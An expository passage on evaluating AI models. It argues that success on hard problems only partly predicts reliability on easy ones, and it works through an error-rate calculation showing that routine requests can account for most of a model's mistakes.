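A correct proof contains many elementary steps, so it is good evidence that the model can perform those steps within a proof, but weaker evidence that it will perform them on their own, such as in an email or a spreadsheet. The 15-puzzle network, for example, could make the last move only at the end of a long game.

Success on hard cases is the strongest evidence of reliability on easy ones when the easy cases have the same form as steps in the hard ones. It is weaker evidence when the easy input looks different or lacks something that was present in every hard case.

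The mix of work also matters. Suppose that 95% of the requests to a model are easy and it gets 2% of them wrong, while it gets 20% of the hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 2.9%,

and about two thirds of its errors come from easy requests. A benchmark made up only of hard problems would measure the 20% and miss the larger source of errors. Someone planning to use the model for routine work would learn more from a few hundred ordinary requests, in the form in which they really arrive, than from another score on hard problems.
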